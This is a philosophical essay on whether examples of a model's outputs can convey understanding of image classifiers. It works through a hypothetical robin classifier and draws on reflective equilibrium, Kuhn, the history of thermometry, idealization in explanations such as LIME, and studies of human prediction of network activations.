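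In the example with the five robins, the kernel treated the lawn photographs as alike. Suppose it compared only the birds, and one of the robins on a lawn had its back to the camera. With the same similarity scores, that robin would become the criticism, and the robin on snow would be as good a prototype as the other three. The program can't determine which comparison is better. According to the 2017 paper on weighted prototypes, Kim and colleagues left the effect of the kernel for future work. A NIPS reviewer of their paper, *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (2016), asked whether one version of the kernel needs the images' labels in advance.

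A penalty can also hide a feature. If it weights differences between neighboring pixels too heavily, it smooths away fine detail, which is half of what a high-low frequency detector responds to. With a different penalty, the researchers might have missed the feature.

Choosing the unit can be harder still. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing obvious in common. They also found that the network has a car neuron in one layer but spreads the same information in the next layer across several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. This makes it confusing to examine one neuron at a time. Even the family of curve detectors had gaps at some angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found more curve detectors that were not visible in single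 neurons.

But a choice of procedure can affect the result without supplying the information in it. One way to check is to keep the procedure the same and change what it examines. The Circuits researchers used the same basic technique on thousands of neurons, and got curves from some and dog heads from others. Nobody could have predicted from the penalty alone which neurons would produce which images, so that information must have come from the network. A kernel that compares pixels fails this check because it selects the same prototypes for every classifier. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar test on saliency maps. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers and found that the maps from some methods hardly changed.

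If the kernel uses the labels, somebody must know that these photographs are labeled "robin", but they don't need to know what the classifier bases that label on, which is what they want the examples to show.

The understanding needed to design a good procedure is therefore usually different from the understanding people gain from it, so the selection version is false as a general claim. The design choices can still mislead people or cause them to miss something, as when an inspector samples only at floor level, but this makes the procedure less reliable rather than circular.

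The objection is stronger when researchers adjust the settings until the pictures make sense to them. For example, they might change the penalty until the output for "robin" looks like a robin, then conclude that the classifier recognizes robins as people do. Their prior idea of a robin would then determine what they found. Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the settings beforehand and using checks that could contradict their first impression, such as sorting images without seeing the activations.

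Someone also has to interpret what the procedure produces, and even experts can't always do so. Short lines perpendicular to the curves appear in visualizations of curve detectors from many networks. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that the lines might come from wheel spokes and clock markings, help with detecting fur, or be a side effect of how the network builds the detectors, but they don't favor any explanation. They also acknowledge making judgment calls in *Curve Detectors*. One neuron looked like an upward curve detector with odd secondary responses until photographs suggested that it responds to the tops of cups and pans.

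The fifteen high-low frequency detectors were confusing too, but the researchers could make sense of them because they already knew what spatial frequency is and that cameras blur backgrounds.

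## Partial understanding can be enough to start with

The third reply to the objection is that people always bring some understanding to an example, as the Circuits researchers did, but can come away with a different one. A little understanding may be enough to start with, if later examples can correct it.

That condition matters because people's initial understanding is often wrong. The person who looked at nine prototypes of "robin" also had some understanding, and it led them to focus on the red breast. So anyone who makes this reply has to explain how people can use examples to correct the assumptions they bring to them.

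### Revising what one already accepts

Elgin's explanation relies on reflective equilibrium, a method that Goodman described in the 1950s and the political philosopher John Rawls later named. People start with whatever beliefs, methods, standards and goals they already accept on a topic. In the 3:16 interview *Understanding in Science and Elsewhere*, Elgin says that what people accept at this stage is just a matter of psychology or sociology. They might think that asparagus is rich in vitamin C. They then drop, change and add commitments until they all fit together.

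According to Malfatti's introduction to the collection *True Enough? Themes from Elgin* (2020), the parts of the result must be consistent and support each other, and the whole must be at least as reasonable as any available alternative. Nobody needs a perfect standard to begin this process. Elgin writes in *True Enough* (2017) that "improvement itself must be measured by current standards".

In *Understanding: reframing automation and assurance*, a paper on safety engineering, Robin Bloomfield (2026) describes how people use their current account of a topic to decide which features an example exemplifies, and how they have to revise that account when an example doesn't fit. Suppose someone thinks the robin classifier goes by red breasts, and interprets nine photographs that way. The tenth photograph shows a brown bird on a lawn, and the classifier labels it "robin" too. They can't interpret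 this one as an example of a red breast, and they notice the problem only because they already had a definite, though mistaken, view of how the classifier works.

In *Epistemic Ecology*, Elgin (2025) holds that whether a position is acceptable depends largely on whether it helps people make further progress. By this standard, "it goes by the red breast" is a better first guess about a model than "it recognizes robins". Both may be false, but it is easier to find a picture that contradicts the first.

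However, an account can be coherent and still be wrong, so Baumberger and Brun (2020), in *Reflective equilibrium and understanding*, also require that people can use the account and that it fits the facts. A person with a coherent but false account of the classifier would fail Mann's test.

### Ducks, geese and pendulums

Reflective equilibrium explains why people revise their views, but not how they come to see a likeness they had missed. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, thought that people learn to see likenesses from corrected examples, without a rule. In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, Kuhn (1974) imagines a boy called Johnny at the zoo with his father, who points out a swan. Johnny then calls another bird a swan, and his father tells him it is a goose. Johnny identifies the next swan correctly, but then mistakes a duck for a goose. After a few more corrections, he can tell swans,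 geese and ducks apart as well as his father can, though neither of them has mentioned a definition.

Johnny could already see that some birds look more alike than others. The corrections changed which differences counted for him. Kuhn knew that any two things are alike in some respect, but he argued that Johnny can learn to group the birds correctly without being able to say how the birds in each group are alike.

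Kuhn thought that physics students learn in much the same way. They often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but can't solve the problems at the end of it. They know Newton's second law, *f* = *ma*, but the law takes a different form in each kind of problem. For a falling body it becomes

*mg* = *m* d<sup>2</sup>*s*/d*t*<sup>2</sup>

and for a simple pendulum it becomes

*mg* sin θ = −*ml* d<sup>2</sup>θ/d*t*<sup>2</sup>

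where *s* is the distance fallen, *l* is the length of the pendulum and θ is its angle from the vertical. Students learn to find the right form by working through solved problems until they can see a new problem as being like an old one. Kuhn calls these solved problems exemplars, which is a different use of the word from Mann's. Working scientists do the same thing, in Kuhn's view. Christiaan Huygens analyzed a pendulum with an extended weight by treating it as many of Galileo's simple pendulums joined together, and Daniel Bernoulli then worked out how fast water flows from a tank by treating it as being like Huygens's pendulum.

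This is a convincing answer to the claim that learners must already know the relevant features, but Johnny had two advantages. One was a father who knew the right answers. A classifier can fill that role, because someone can guess its label for a new picture and then check. The other was that there are no birds halfway between a swan and a goose. Kuhn says people would need a definition if the kinds shaded into each other. The classes of an image classifier can meet anywhere, including between two pictures that look the same to a person, so someone who has learned to judge the typical cases may still not know where the class ends.

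### How thermometers improved without a reliable thermometer

Johnny's corrections were reliable from the start. The history of the thermometer is a harder case, because nobody had the right answers. In 1693, Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker kept a private standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another", as quoted in NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*. To make thermometers comparable, people needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. But it seems they needed a thermometer they already trusted to find out whether an event was a fixed point.

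Chang (2004), in *Inventing Temperature*, describes how scientists solved this problem in stages, beginning with people's ability to feel that one thing is hotter than another. Scientists found that the liquid in a glass tube usually rose when things felt warmer, and this was their reason to trust the tube. Chang calls the tube a thermoscope because it could show that one thing was hotter than another but had no meaningful numbers.

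Then they found cases where the thermoscope's reading didn't match what people felt. If someone holds one hand in cold water and the other in hot water, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. The thermoscope gives a single reading. People had trusted it because it agreed with their sensations, and now they used it to correct those sensations. Under Chang's "principle of respect", a new standard has to agree broadly with the old one but can correct it in particular cases. People respected sensation because they had nothing better to start from, not because anyone had shown it to be accurate.

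Thermoscopes let people look for fixed points. Early candidates included the heat of blood, melting butter and the air in deep cellars. Melting ice and boiling water worked better, but the temperature of boiling water still varied with the air pressure and the vessel. Water without dissolved air could also get well above the usual boiling point before it boiled. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* recounts that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to bring order to the subject. The committee recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water.

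With two fixed points, one can make a scale by marking 0 at melting ice and 100 at boiling water and dividing the space between them evenly. But this assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it warms, and different liquids gave different readings. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer marked the same way read about 44. To find out which was right, one would have to compare each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, which was what the thermometers were supposed to measure. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, and it closely resembles the reading version of the objection.

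The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this problem by mixing water. Equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should give a mixture halfway between them, and other proportions should give other known temperatures. NYU's notes reproduce results that De Luc published in 1772, on a scale where water boils at 80. A mercury thermometer read 38.6 when the mixture should have been at 40, and 74.7 when it should have been at 75. De Luc concluded that mercury was nearly accurate. However, his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, and critics pointed out that he had no way of knowing this.

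In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found a test that avoided such assumptions. If one kind of thermometer shows the true temperature, then all thermometers of that kind must agree. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because their readings depended on the type of glass. Air thermometers passed it, even with air at different densities. Passing didn't prove that air expands evenly, and as NYU's notes point out, Regnault tested the thermometers only up to about 340°C. But he could rule out mercury thermometers at high temperatures without knowing any true temperature.

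William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature using the theory of heat, so that the definition didn't depend on any particular substance. To find out how far air thermometers departed from this absolute scale, Thomson and James Joule forced gases through a porous plug and measured how much the gases cooled. They had to measure the cooling with ordinary thermometers, and then used the results to correct such thermometers.

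Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, by analogy with a method in mathematics. To find the square root of 2, one can start with any positive guess *x* and repeatedly replace it with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. Starting from 5 gives 2.7, then 1.72, 1.441 and 1.4145, which is close to the right answer of 1.4142. A bad first guess does no lasting harm because each step uses the number 2, which doesn't depend on the guess. The scientists had no known answer to aim for, but they had facts that didn't depend on their opinions, such as whether two air thermometers agreed. For someone trying to understand a classifier, the labels it gives to new pictures are facts of this kind, and they take seconds to obtain.

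### From cases to general ideas and back

A classifier also has to learn which pictures belong together without anyone giving it a rule. Buckner uses this to solve the historical problems of how people form general ideas from conflicting cases and how they find suitable cases to reason with. The deep convolutional networks he discusses alternate between filtering and pooling. Filtering checks each small region of a picture for a pattern, such as a vertical edge, and scores how well the region matches. Pooling then keeps only the highest score from each group of neighboring regions.

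Suppose the filter produces 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0 for four neighboring regions. Pooling keeps the largest, 0.9. If the edge moves one region to the right, the numbers might become 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and pooling still keeps 0.9. The next layer therefore receives only the edge's approximate location. After many rounds of this, the network's outputs for two photographs of a chair from different angles can be closer to each other than to its output for a photograph of a table, even if the two photographs had few pixels in common. Training on labeled pictures adjusted the filters, so nobody had to define a chair.

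Going from a general representation back to a particular image is harder, because pooling discards detail. A network that generates pictures has to fill in likely details, for example by assuming that neighboring pixels have similar contrast. Buckner describes one that drew chairs from many angles and also produced plausible new chairs intermediate between two others. On this view, because a layered network can go in both directions, Locke was right that the mind can form general representations, and Berkeley and Hume were right that it reasons with particular cases.

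This is another reason to reject the selection version, since a system can produce suitable examples before anybody has stated a rule for choosing them. It helps a human reader much less, because the network groups things using its filters, and a person doesn't acquire those filters by looking at the chairs it draws. Buckner thinks the brain's visual areas work on similar principles, but that people can't observe the process by introspection. Buckner suggests that a picture of the general representation itself, if someone could make one, might look more like a cubist painting than an ordinary chair.

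Readers' own visual systems already let them recognize a beak from many angles, so the examples don't have to teach them that. But readers may not group pictures the way the classifier does. Buckner discusses adversarial examples, in which a little added noise, barely visible to a person, makes a network confidently choose a wrong label. Readers still need a way to find out where their own sense of similarity has misled them.

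### When correction makes a mistake harder to remove

Repeated correction could also make a misunderstanding worse, because someone who starts with a wrong reading can interpret each new example to fit it and become more confident each time. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, points out that people can dismiss awkward data as noise or interference, and that whether this seems plausible depends partly on the theory they already hold. A person who believes the red breast matters could dismiss the brown bird on the lawn as one of the classifier's occasional errors. The Circuits researchers treated the curve detector's weak responses in a similar way.

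Bloomfield also warns that reflective equilibrium tends towards stability, so people may try to force something new into old categories. According to Bloomfield, Elgin answers that coherent fictions are harder to maintain than philosophers imagine. People who make things up can keep their beliefs about the world consistent, but only by ignoring their own standards for what to believe. This seems true of elaborate delusions, but it is less reassuring about the robin classifier. There, a mistaken reader may violate no standard, because they have nine photographs in favor of the red breast and no evidence against it.

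Baumberger and Brun add the stricter requirement that enough of a person's commitments be credible for reasons other than how well they fit together. In *Epistemic Ecology*, Elgin makes the related point that responsible disagreement is valuable because other people may notice what one has overlooked. Both would help, but two people who know about robins may well make the same mistake about the classifier, so it is better to look for evidence that would come out differently if they were wrong.

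Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that explanations based on XAI methods should be taken seriously only if they can be tested. They compare untested explanations to "just so stories" in evolutionary biology, where an inventive enough person can always think of a use that a trait might have had. To be testable, an explanation has to be precise enough that we can say in advance what result would count against it. The test should also distinguish it from rival explanations. For example, when the botanist Robert Brown saw grains from pollen moving about in water, one possible explanation was a vital force. He then tried particles of lifeless matter, and they moved too, which counted against the vital force.

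To make the idea exact, Boge and Mosig borrow a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E:

power(E, H) = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

All the probabilities take earlier evidence into account. The value is close to 1 if H explains E well, 0 if H is irrelevant to E, and close to −1 if H would have explained the opposite. In an ideal test, H has a power close to 1 for the actual result, and its rival has a power close to 1 for the opposite result.

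One of their examples is a network that classifies images of tissue as cancerous or not. A map of the regions that mattered most suggested that the network had learned to find cancerous cells, but it might have responded to something else, such as bright pixels. In a second experiment, the researchers stained the tissue to show where the tumors were, and the stained regions were consistent with the map. The staining provided evidence that they could not have gotten by looking at the same images again. But cancerous regions could also be bright, so changing the brightness would have tested more directly what the network used.

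Boge and Mosig also consider a version of the circularity objection. Scientists must be able to interpret the output of an XAI method before they can use it to understand anything, so understanding seems to depend on prior understanding. Boge and Mosig reply that these are different kinds of understanding. To interpret a map, scientists need to be able to draw inferences from it, which requires less than understanding why the phenomenon occurs.

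### One cycle with the robin classifier

A test can overturn a first misreading. Suppose that after seeing nine prototypes, someone is 80% confident that the robin classifier depends on the red breast and 20% confident that it depends on the lawn. Ten more prototypes with both features would not change these confidence levels, because the classifier would label them all "robin" under either guess.

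The person therefore recolors the breast gray in one photograph and leaves the lawn alone. If the classifier depends on the breast, the label will probably disappear, say with probability 0.9. If it depends on the lawn, the label will probably stay, and the chance that it disappears is only 0.1. The classifier still labels the picture "robin". By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it depends on the breast is now

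(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

If the label also stays on a second recolored photograph, and the two results are independent, the probability falls to 0.05. By Boge and Mosig's measure, the lawn guess has a power of 0.91 for this pair of results, and the breast guess has a power of 0.91 for the label disappearing from at least one photograph. This is therefore close to an ideal test.

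The person now guesses that the classifier depends on the lawn, and replaces the grass with paving in 20 photographs. To check that the editing itself isn't responsible, they also replace the grass with different grass, and the labels stay. With paving, the label disappears from 14 photographs and stays on six. They compare those six and notice a bird feeder in five of them, which they had overlooked before. They revise their guess: either a lawn or a feeder is enough for the label. When they remove both, the label disappears from 19 of the 20.

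The feeder wasn't among their first guesses. They found it because a precise guess failed on particular pictures, which they could then compare. Beforehand, they only needed to be able to recognize a lawn and a feeder. If the classifier had depended on a watermark instead, none of these edits would have changed the label, which would at least have shown that their guesses were wrong.

All this requires access to the classifier and a way to alter pictures. A person who receives a fixed page of examples can form the first guess but can't test it unless the page also includes altered pictures and the labels the classifier gave them. Even the person with full access still can't explain one photograph in 20, and whether another round of testing is worthwhile depends on how they want to use the explanation.

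## How much understanding an explanation has to give

Suppose a reader studies a page of photographs that the robin classifier labels "robin", then guesses its labels for 100 new, typical photographs of robins in gardens, ducks on ponds and woodpeckers on tree trunks. The reader guesses 95 correctly and thinks the classifier relies on the red breast. The reader then sees ten photographs of robins on snow, and the classifier labels only two of them "robin". The reader can't explain why, because the breasts are just as red.

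The person who tested the classifier by altering photographs could tell them that it responds to a lawn or a feeder, and that snow has covered the lawns. The other two photographs have feeders. In the typical photographs, the robins had a lawn or a feeder as well as a red breast, and most of the other birds had none of these, so the wrong rule usually gave the right answer.

The page of examples helped the reader predict typical labels, which required very little prior knowledge, but it didn't show why the classifier does what it does. It is much less clear that a better page could have shown this to a reader who didn't already know a lot about the classifier. So people may disagree about the circularity objection simply because they expect different things from an explanation.

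### Predicting without explaining

Many philosophers describe understanding in terms of what a person can do. Alison Hills lists several abilities that go with understanding why something is so, such as following an explanation, giving it in one's own words and drawing conclusions about similar cases. Stephen Grimm adds answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, combine such lists with others from psychology and education. They sort the abilities that matter for XAI into six clusters, which the reader has to very different degrees:

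| Ability | For the robin classifier | Does the reader have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Knowing what the output refers to | Yes |
| Assessing | Noticing when a label is wrong | Yes, from knowing about birds |
| Predicting | Anticipating the label of a new photograph | On typical photographs |
| Intervening | Changing a photograph, or the classifier, to get a certain label | No, they would try a redder breast |
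| Explaining | Saying what led to a label | No |
| Designing | Specifying the parts of such a classifier and how they work together | No |

The later abilities tend to be harder to acquire, but a person can have one without having all the earlier ones. Speith and colleagues point out that someone can learn to predict a system just by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing what causes what. Intervening usually requires more understanding, because one has to reason backwards from the desired result to the change that would produce it.

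They don't think every explanation should aim for the hardest abilities. In their main example, a program ranks job applicants, and a rejected applicant called April suspects discrimination. She needs to be able to assess what led to her rejection, while a developer who wants to make the program fairer needs to be able to intervene on it.

One objection is that people can seem to have an ability without understanding anything, for instance by parroting an explanation or making a lucky guess. Speith and colleagues reply that parroting isn't really explaining and lucky guessing isn't really predicting, and that researchers can detect both by asking about a range of altered cases. But the robin reader had a rule that works on typical photographs, so they weren't just lucky, and only an unusual case revealed the problem.

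Mann, one of these authors, would have trouble classifying this reader. By her standards, the reader judges typical cases well enough for many purposes but can't predict what happens to a label when snow replaces the lawn.

Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, thinks abilities are too broad a category. Good eyesight is an ability, but people with perfect vision don't understand more than people who see slightly less well. Stuart says understanding requires skills, which people learn by practice and can control, such as finding tumors in x-rays. A person can have such a skill without being able to describe the method. This account seems to credit the robin reader with some understanding, since that reader may have worked hard to learn to predict the labels. But Stuart also holds that a skill is better developed the more it withstands changes in the environment, and the robin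 reader's skill fails when there is snow.

### The same reader in summer and winter

The failure on snow is more serious the more often the reader encounters it. If robins on snow make up 5% of the photographs and the rest are typical, a reader who keeps relying on the red breast will predict 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 91% of the labels correctly. If a hard winter raises the share to 60%, that reader's accuracy falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 50%.

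The reader can predict the labels more accurately without finding out what went wrong. If they add the rule "never on snow", they will be right 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 86% of the time in the winter case. But the new rule doesn't help them predict the label of a robin on a gravel path, or tell which two of the ten robins on snow will get the right label.

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt holds that what counts as understanding depends on context, including what people in a field have learned to do with their theories. In the seventeenth century, most natural philosophers found mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact. In the eighteenth, after Newton's success, their successors treated action at a distance as a model of intelligibility. De Regt also distinguishes understanding from knowing a cause. A student who answers that carbon dioxide causes global warming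 may be right, but doesn't understand the warming without some model of the climate that connects the two. Similarly, if the robin reader were told "it's the lawn", they would know the cause of most of the failures, but they would understand the failures, in de Regt's sense, only if they could use this information, for instance to work out what would happen on gravel.

Andrés Páez applies ideas of this kind to machine learning in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019). He argues that researchers should stop looking for explanations in the strict philosophical sense and ask what helps particular users to understand. A subway map helps passengers because it distorts the distances between stations while getting the lines and intersections right. A doctor and a computer scientist may need different "maps" of the same model.

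This view is called "pragmatic", but it sets a high standard for explanations. Páez distinguishes a functional understanding of a model, which covers only how its outputs vary with its inputs, from an understanding of how its parts depend on one another. Functional understanding is risky because patterns in past data may not hold in future data, for example when photographs of a garden in summer are followed by photographs of it in winter. Páez also argues that a person can't really understand a single decision without understanding something of the model behind it. In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, he objects that methods for finding the smallest change that would alter an output show people how to change the output but don't help them understand why it changes.

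The robin reader doesn't meet this standard, and the person who discovered the lawn and the feeder probably doesn't either. Páez says that people who change a model's inputs and watch the results get only weakly supported generalizations. That seems too strict, and it fits badly with his own remark that people can begin to understand a system by adjusting a lever and observing the effects. Replacing the grass with different grass, and then with paving, is a controlled experiment. It can establish that the lawn affects the label, but not how the network detects lawns or what it will do with scenes unlike those the person has tried.

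### A burned house and a collapsed bridge

On a factive view of understanding, a person doesn't understand something if their account of it is false. Páez discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which a man believes that vandals burned down his house when faulty wiring caused the fire. Pritchard concludes that the man doesn't understand why his house burned down, even if his story is coherent.

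Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newton's physics to explain why a bridge collapsed. Newton's physics is strictly speaking false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse. This is a good argument against requiring every claim to be true. But the reader in the robin example is more like the owner of the house than the engineer, because Newton's equations give almost exactly the right forces for a bridge, and "red breast" isn't an approximation of "lawn or feeder".

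Some philosophers therefore require only the central claims to be true. Suppose a second reader has never noticed the feeders and says that the classifier relies on the lawn. This reader can explain the eight failures on snow but not the two successes. By this moderate standard, they probably understand the failures, because the feeders are peripheral to them. But the feeders are central to explaining the two successes, so even by this standard, whether the reader understands depends partly on which question is asked.

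If every claim had to be true and nothing could be left out, probably nobody would understand a large network. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, summarizes Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz's dilemma that a completely accurate account of such a network is too complicated for people to use, while any account they can use contains simplifications. Oh also cites proofs that, for most models of any complexity, it is computationally intractable to find an explanation that is both easy to interpret and faithful to the model. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the same conflict from the designer's side, where explanations range from faithful ones that nobody can use to helpful stories with little connection to the model.

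### What an explanation may leave out

One such simplification is an example that shows only a model's most influential features. A widely used method called LIME can produce one from a photograph. It grays out many different combinations of the photograph's parts and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula in which each part adds to the score or subtracts from it, and shows the photograph with everything gray except the parts that mattered most. For a photograph of a robin in a garden, the result might show the lawn and the feeder but not the bird.

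The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to all such after-the-fact explanations. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote in 2019, in a passage that Páez quotes. She reasons that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the original model. Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should use models simple enough to understand directly, which she argues are often just as accurate.

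The grayed-out picture could mislead someone about a small effect. When the tester removed both the lawn and the feeder from 20 photographs, one kept its label. Suppose the red breast has a small effect, which was just enough to keep the label in that case. Someone who concludes from the gray area that the bird makes no difference will be wrong about this photograph, and they can't tell that from the picture.

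The philosopher Will Fleisher replies that science is full of useful explanations that are wrong in this way. The ideal gas law, for example, treats a gas as if its molecules never attracted one another. They do, but the law is simple and gives nearly the right pressure in many conditions, and students who learn it understand gases better than before. Fleisher calls deliberate falsehoods of this kind idealizations, and argues that LIME's simple formulas offer three of the same benefits:

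- They are simple enough for people to follow.
- They flag what makes no important difference, by setting its effect to zero.
- They focus on one pattern by leaving out others that are real but would obscure it.

Fleisher illustrates the third benefit with a model of why vampire bats share food with others that have failed to feed. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, and sexual reproduction does affect how traits spread, but leaving it out makes it easier to see that bats that return favors do better in the long run.

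LIME can reveal something true. In a well-known case that Fleisher discusses, a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background. LIME's simple formula worked nothing like the classifier, but it still showed developers what was wrong.

Fleisher's argument is convincing as a reply to the claim that simplified explanations can never give understanding. He grants that current methods often disagree about which features mattered, and that some are easy to manipulate. Flagging also has a problem. It works because a competent user, such as a physicist who knows that molecules attract one another, sees at once that the zero isn't meant literally. Someone reading the robin explanation may not know that LIME considers only fairly small changes to one photograph, and that a gray area could matter a great deal if it changed more. They could easily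 take "gray here" to mean "irrelevant everywhere". The explanation then requires some of the knowledge that beginners lack, which is the reading version of the objection again.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, but asks how to tell an idealization from a deceptive explanation. The fact that physicists also simplify is not enough to justify an explanation, since misleading explanations simplify too. Sullivan examines leading methods that rank features or find counterfactuals, concludes that they are subject to "idealization failure", and suggests remedies. Explanations can deceive without anyone intending it. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces some of this deception to technical limitations, human biases and the priorities of organizations.

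The answer to Sullivan's question about the grayed-out picture depends on the reader. The picture correctly shows a developer whether the classifier relies on the background, even though it hides the small effect of the breast. But it would mislead someone who wants to know what will happen to the one photograph in 20.

### Objects in the mirror

Elgin goes further than Fleisher needs to. She argues that some of the best representations in science are "felicitous falsehoods", whose inaccuracy doesn't stop them from doing their job, and that an account therefore needn't be true to be acceptable. One of her examples is the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics. If a fraction *p* of the copies of a gene in a population are of type A, and the remaining fraction *q* are of type a, then in the next generation the model predicts

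AA: *p*<sup>2</sup>, Aa: 2*pq*, aa: *q*<sup>2</sup>

With *p* = 0.6, this gives 36%, 48% and 16%. The result assumes an infinite population that mates at random, without mutation or natural selection. No such population exists, but biologists need the model as a baseline for measuring the effect of, say, migration.

Frigg and Nguyen (2019), in *Mirrors without warnings*, reply that Elgin gives up truth too quickly. They describe a conflict between three claims: an account must be true to be acceptable, scientific models should be taken literally, and many acceptable models are literally false. Elgin rejects the first claim, but Frigg and Nguyen reject the second, because people often read representations non-literally. For example, nobody who sees Chicago and London 40 centimeters apart on a map thinks the cities are that close. At a scale of one millimeter to ten miles, the map correctly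 represents them as about 4,000 miles apart.

Frigg and Nguyen call such a translation rule a key. In their account, a model refers to something and exemplifies certain features, and the key converts those features into the ones that the model attributes to its subject. Sometimes the key leaves the features unchanged, as with a tailor's swatch. A car's wing mirror needs a different key, so many carry a warning that objects are closer than they appear. Biologists using the Hardy–Weinberg model read an "infinite" population as one "large enough for chance to make little difference", which can be true of a real population.

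Frigg and Nguyen take this idea partly from Elgin. By her definition, a representation can attribute to its subject either the features it exemplifies or related ones. She mentions a caricature whose enormous nose conveys that the person is nosy. Frigg and Nguyen admit that their arguments aren't decisive, but their approach has the advantage of letting philosophers keep the ordinary requirement of truth.

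It also suggests a remedy for the grayed-out picture. The picture can be accurate when read with the key "small changes to the gray areas would rarely alter the label of a photograph like this one", and even someone with a factive view could then accept it. Without the key, the robin reader misreads the picture, like a driver who looks into a wing mirror as if it were a bathroom mirror. The makers of an explanation can print the key next to the picture. They don't have to understand the classifier, because the key describes the explanation method, and people can learn the key from examples of other classifiers.

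Sometimes, though, people have to work out how to interpret a representation before they can learn from it. Engineers who pull a model ship through a tank can't calculate the full-size ship's resistance by multiplying the model's by the scale, because water affects small objects disproportionately. They had to study how the two resistances are related before they could use the model. The unexplained short lines in images of curve detectors suggest that feature visualizations may need similar study.

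### What the reader has to bring

If success means predicting typical labels, the reader doesn't need to consider the relevant feature. They never thought of lawns, but they could predict the labels from a red breast, which usually appeared with a lawn. This required them to see the color of a bird, which is much less than understanding the classifier, so the explanation isn't circular. But requiring so little also makes the success less impressive.

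To explain why the model fails on snow, the reader must consider the lawn as a possible feature and see examples that separate it from the robin's breast, such as the same robin on grass and on snow. This is harder, but a teacher can supply the pair, or the reader can find it by testing the model. Either way, the reader ends up understanding much more than they did at the start.

Páez's standard is the hardest to reach with examples. If nobody can understand a decision without some understanding of the model as a whole, examples of its decisions are a poor place for a beginner to start. Páez recommends starting with a simplified model of the whole system, such as a short decision tree, which only has to be close enough to the original for the user's purpose. He also allows understanding to come in degrees, so a person can start with less understanding than they will gain. Needing some understanding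 to gain more is therefore not a vicious circle, but examples can provide only part of what the person needs.

The first standard is reasonable for people who just want to know what is visiting their garden, but not for someone who uses the classifier to count robins from year to year, because a snowy winter would look like a collapse in the population.

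## Whether people learn what a model does from examples

If the reading version is correct, people who don't already understand a model should learn nothing from examples of what it does. Researchers can test this by showing people examples and asking them to predict the model's output in new cases. Mann would test understanding the same way. A model is simulatable if people can make such predictions. DARPA, the US defense research agency, defined the term roughly this way for its explainable AI program, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

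People can score well at predicting a model's decisions without having learned from the examples. A good bird classifier labels most robins "robin", so an ornithologist could predict most of its labels without seeing any examples. To tell how much readers learned from the examples, one needs a comparison group and has to know who or what picked the examples and what the readers already knew.

Several experiments of this kind with human readers date from 2020 to 2023 and used models that are small by 2026 standards. Some newer studies use language models as the readers, which is cheaper but creates a new problem.

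### Nine photographs or nine computed images

Mann ranked feature visualizations above ordinary photographs, while Poché and colleagues thought people need realistic images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared the two kinds of image using InceptionV1, the network the Circuits researchers studied. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated one part of the network and nine that activated it very weakly. The participant then decided which of two new photographs would also strongly activate that part. The 18 images were either feature visualizations or photographs, which a program had selected from a collection of 50,000 by how strongly they activated the part.

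Ten people who were familiar with neural networks chose correctly in 92% of trials when they had photographs, and in 82% when they had feature visualizations. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. If people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with visualizations. They also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger, 91% to 72%.

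This is good evidence that people can learn something about a network from examples, because they could hardly do the task without the examples. It also counts against Mann's ranking, at least for this task. The photographs arguably had an unfair advantage, since the two test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues argue that people mostly want to know how a network responds to natural images, which seems a fair reply.

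But the participants may not have found the feature that mattered. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated the Circuits researchers' curve detector showed clocks. Someone who has seen nine clocks and must choose between a tenth clock and an empty field will choose correctly even if they think the neuron detects clocks. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had picked the right photograph, and didn't know how the participants had done it.

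Having images to compare seems to have helped people. They were right 73% of the time when they saw only one strongly activating photograph, and more often when they saw more images or weakly activating ones as well. Three participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. One would expect this if people learn which features matter by comparing cases.

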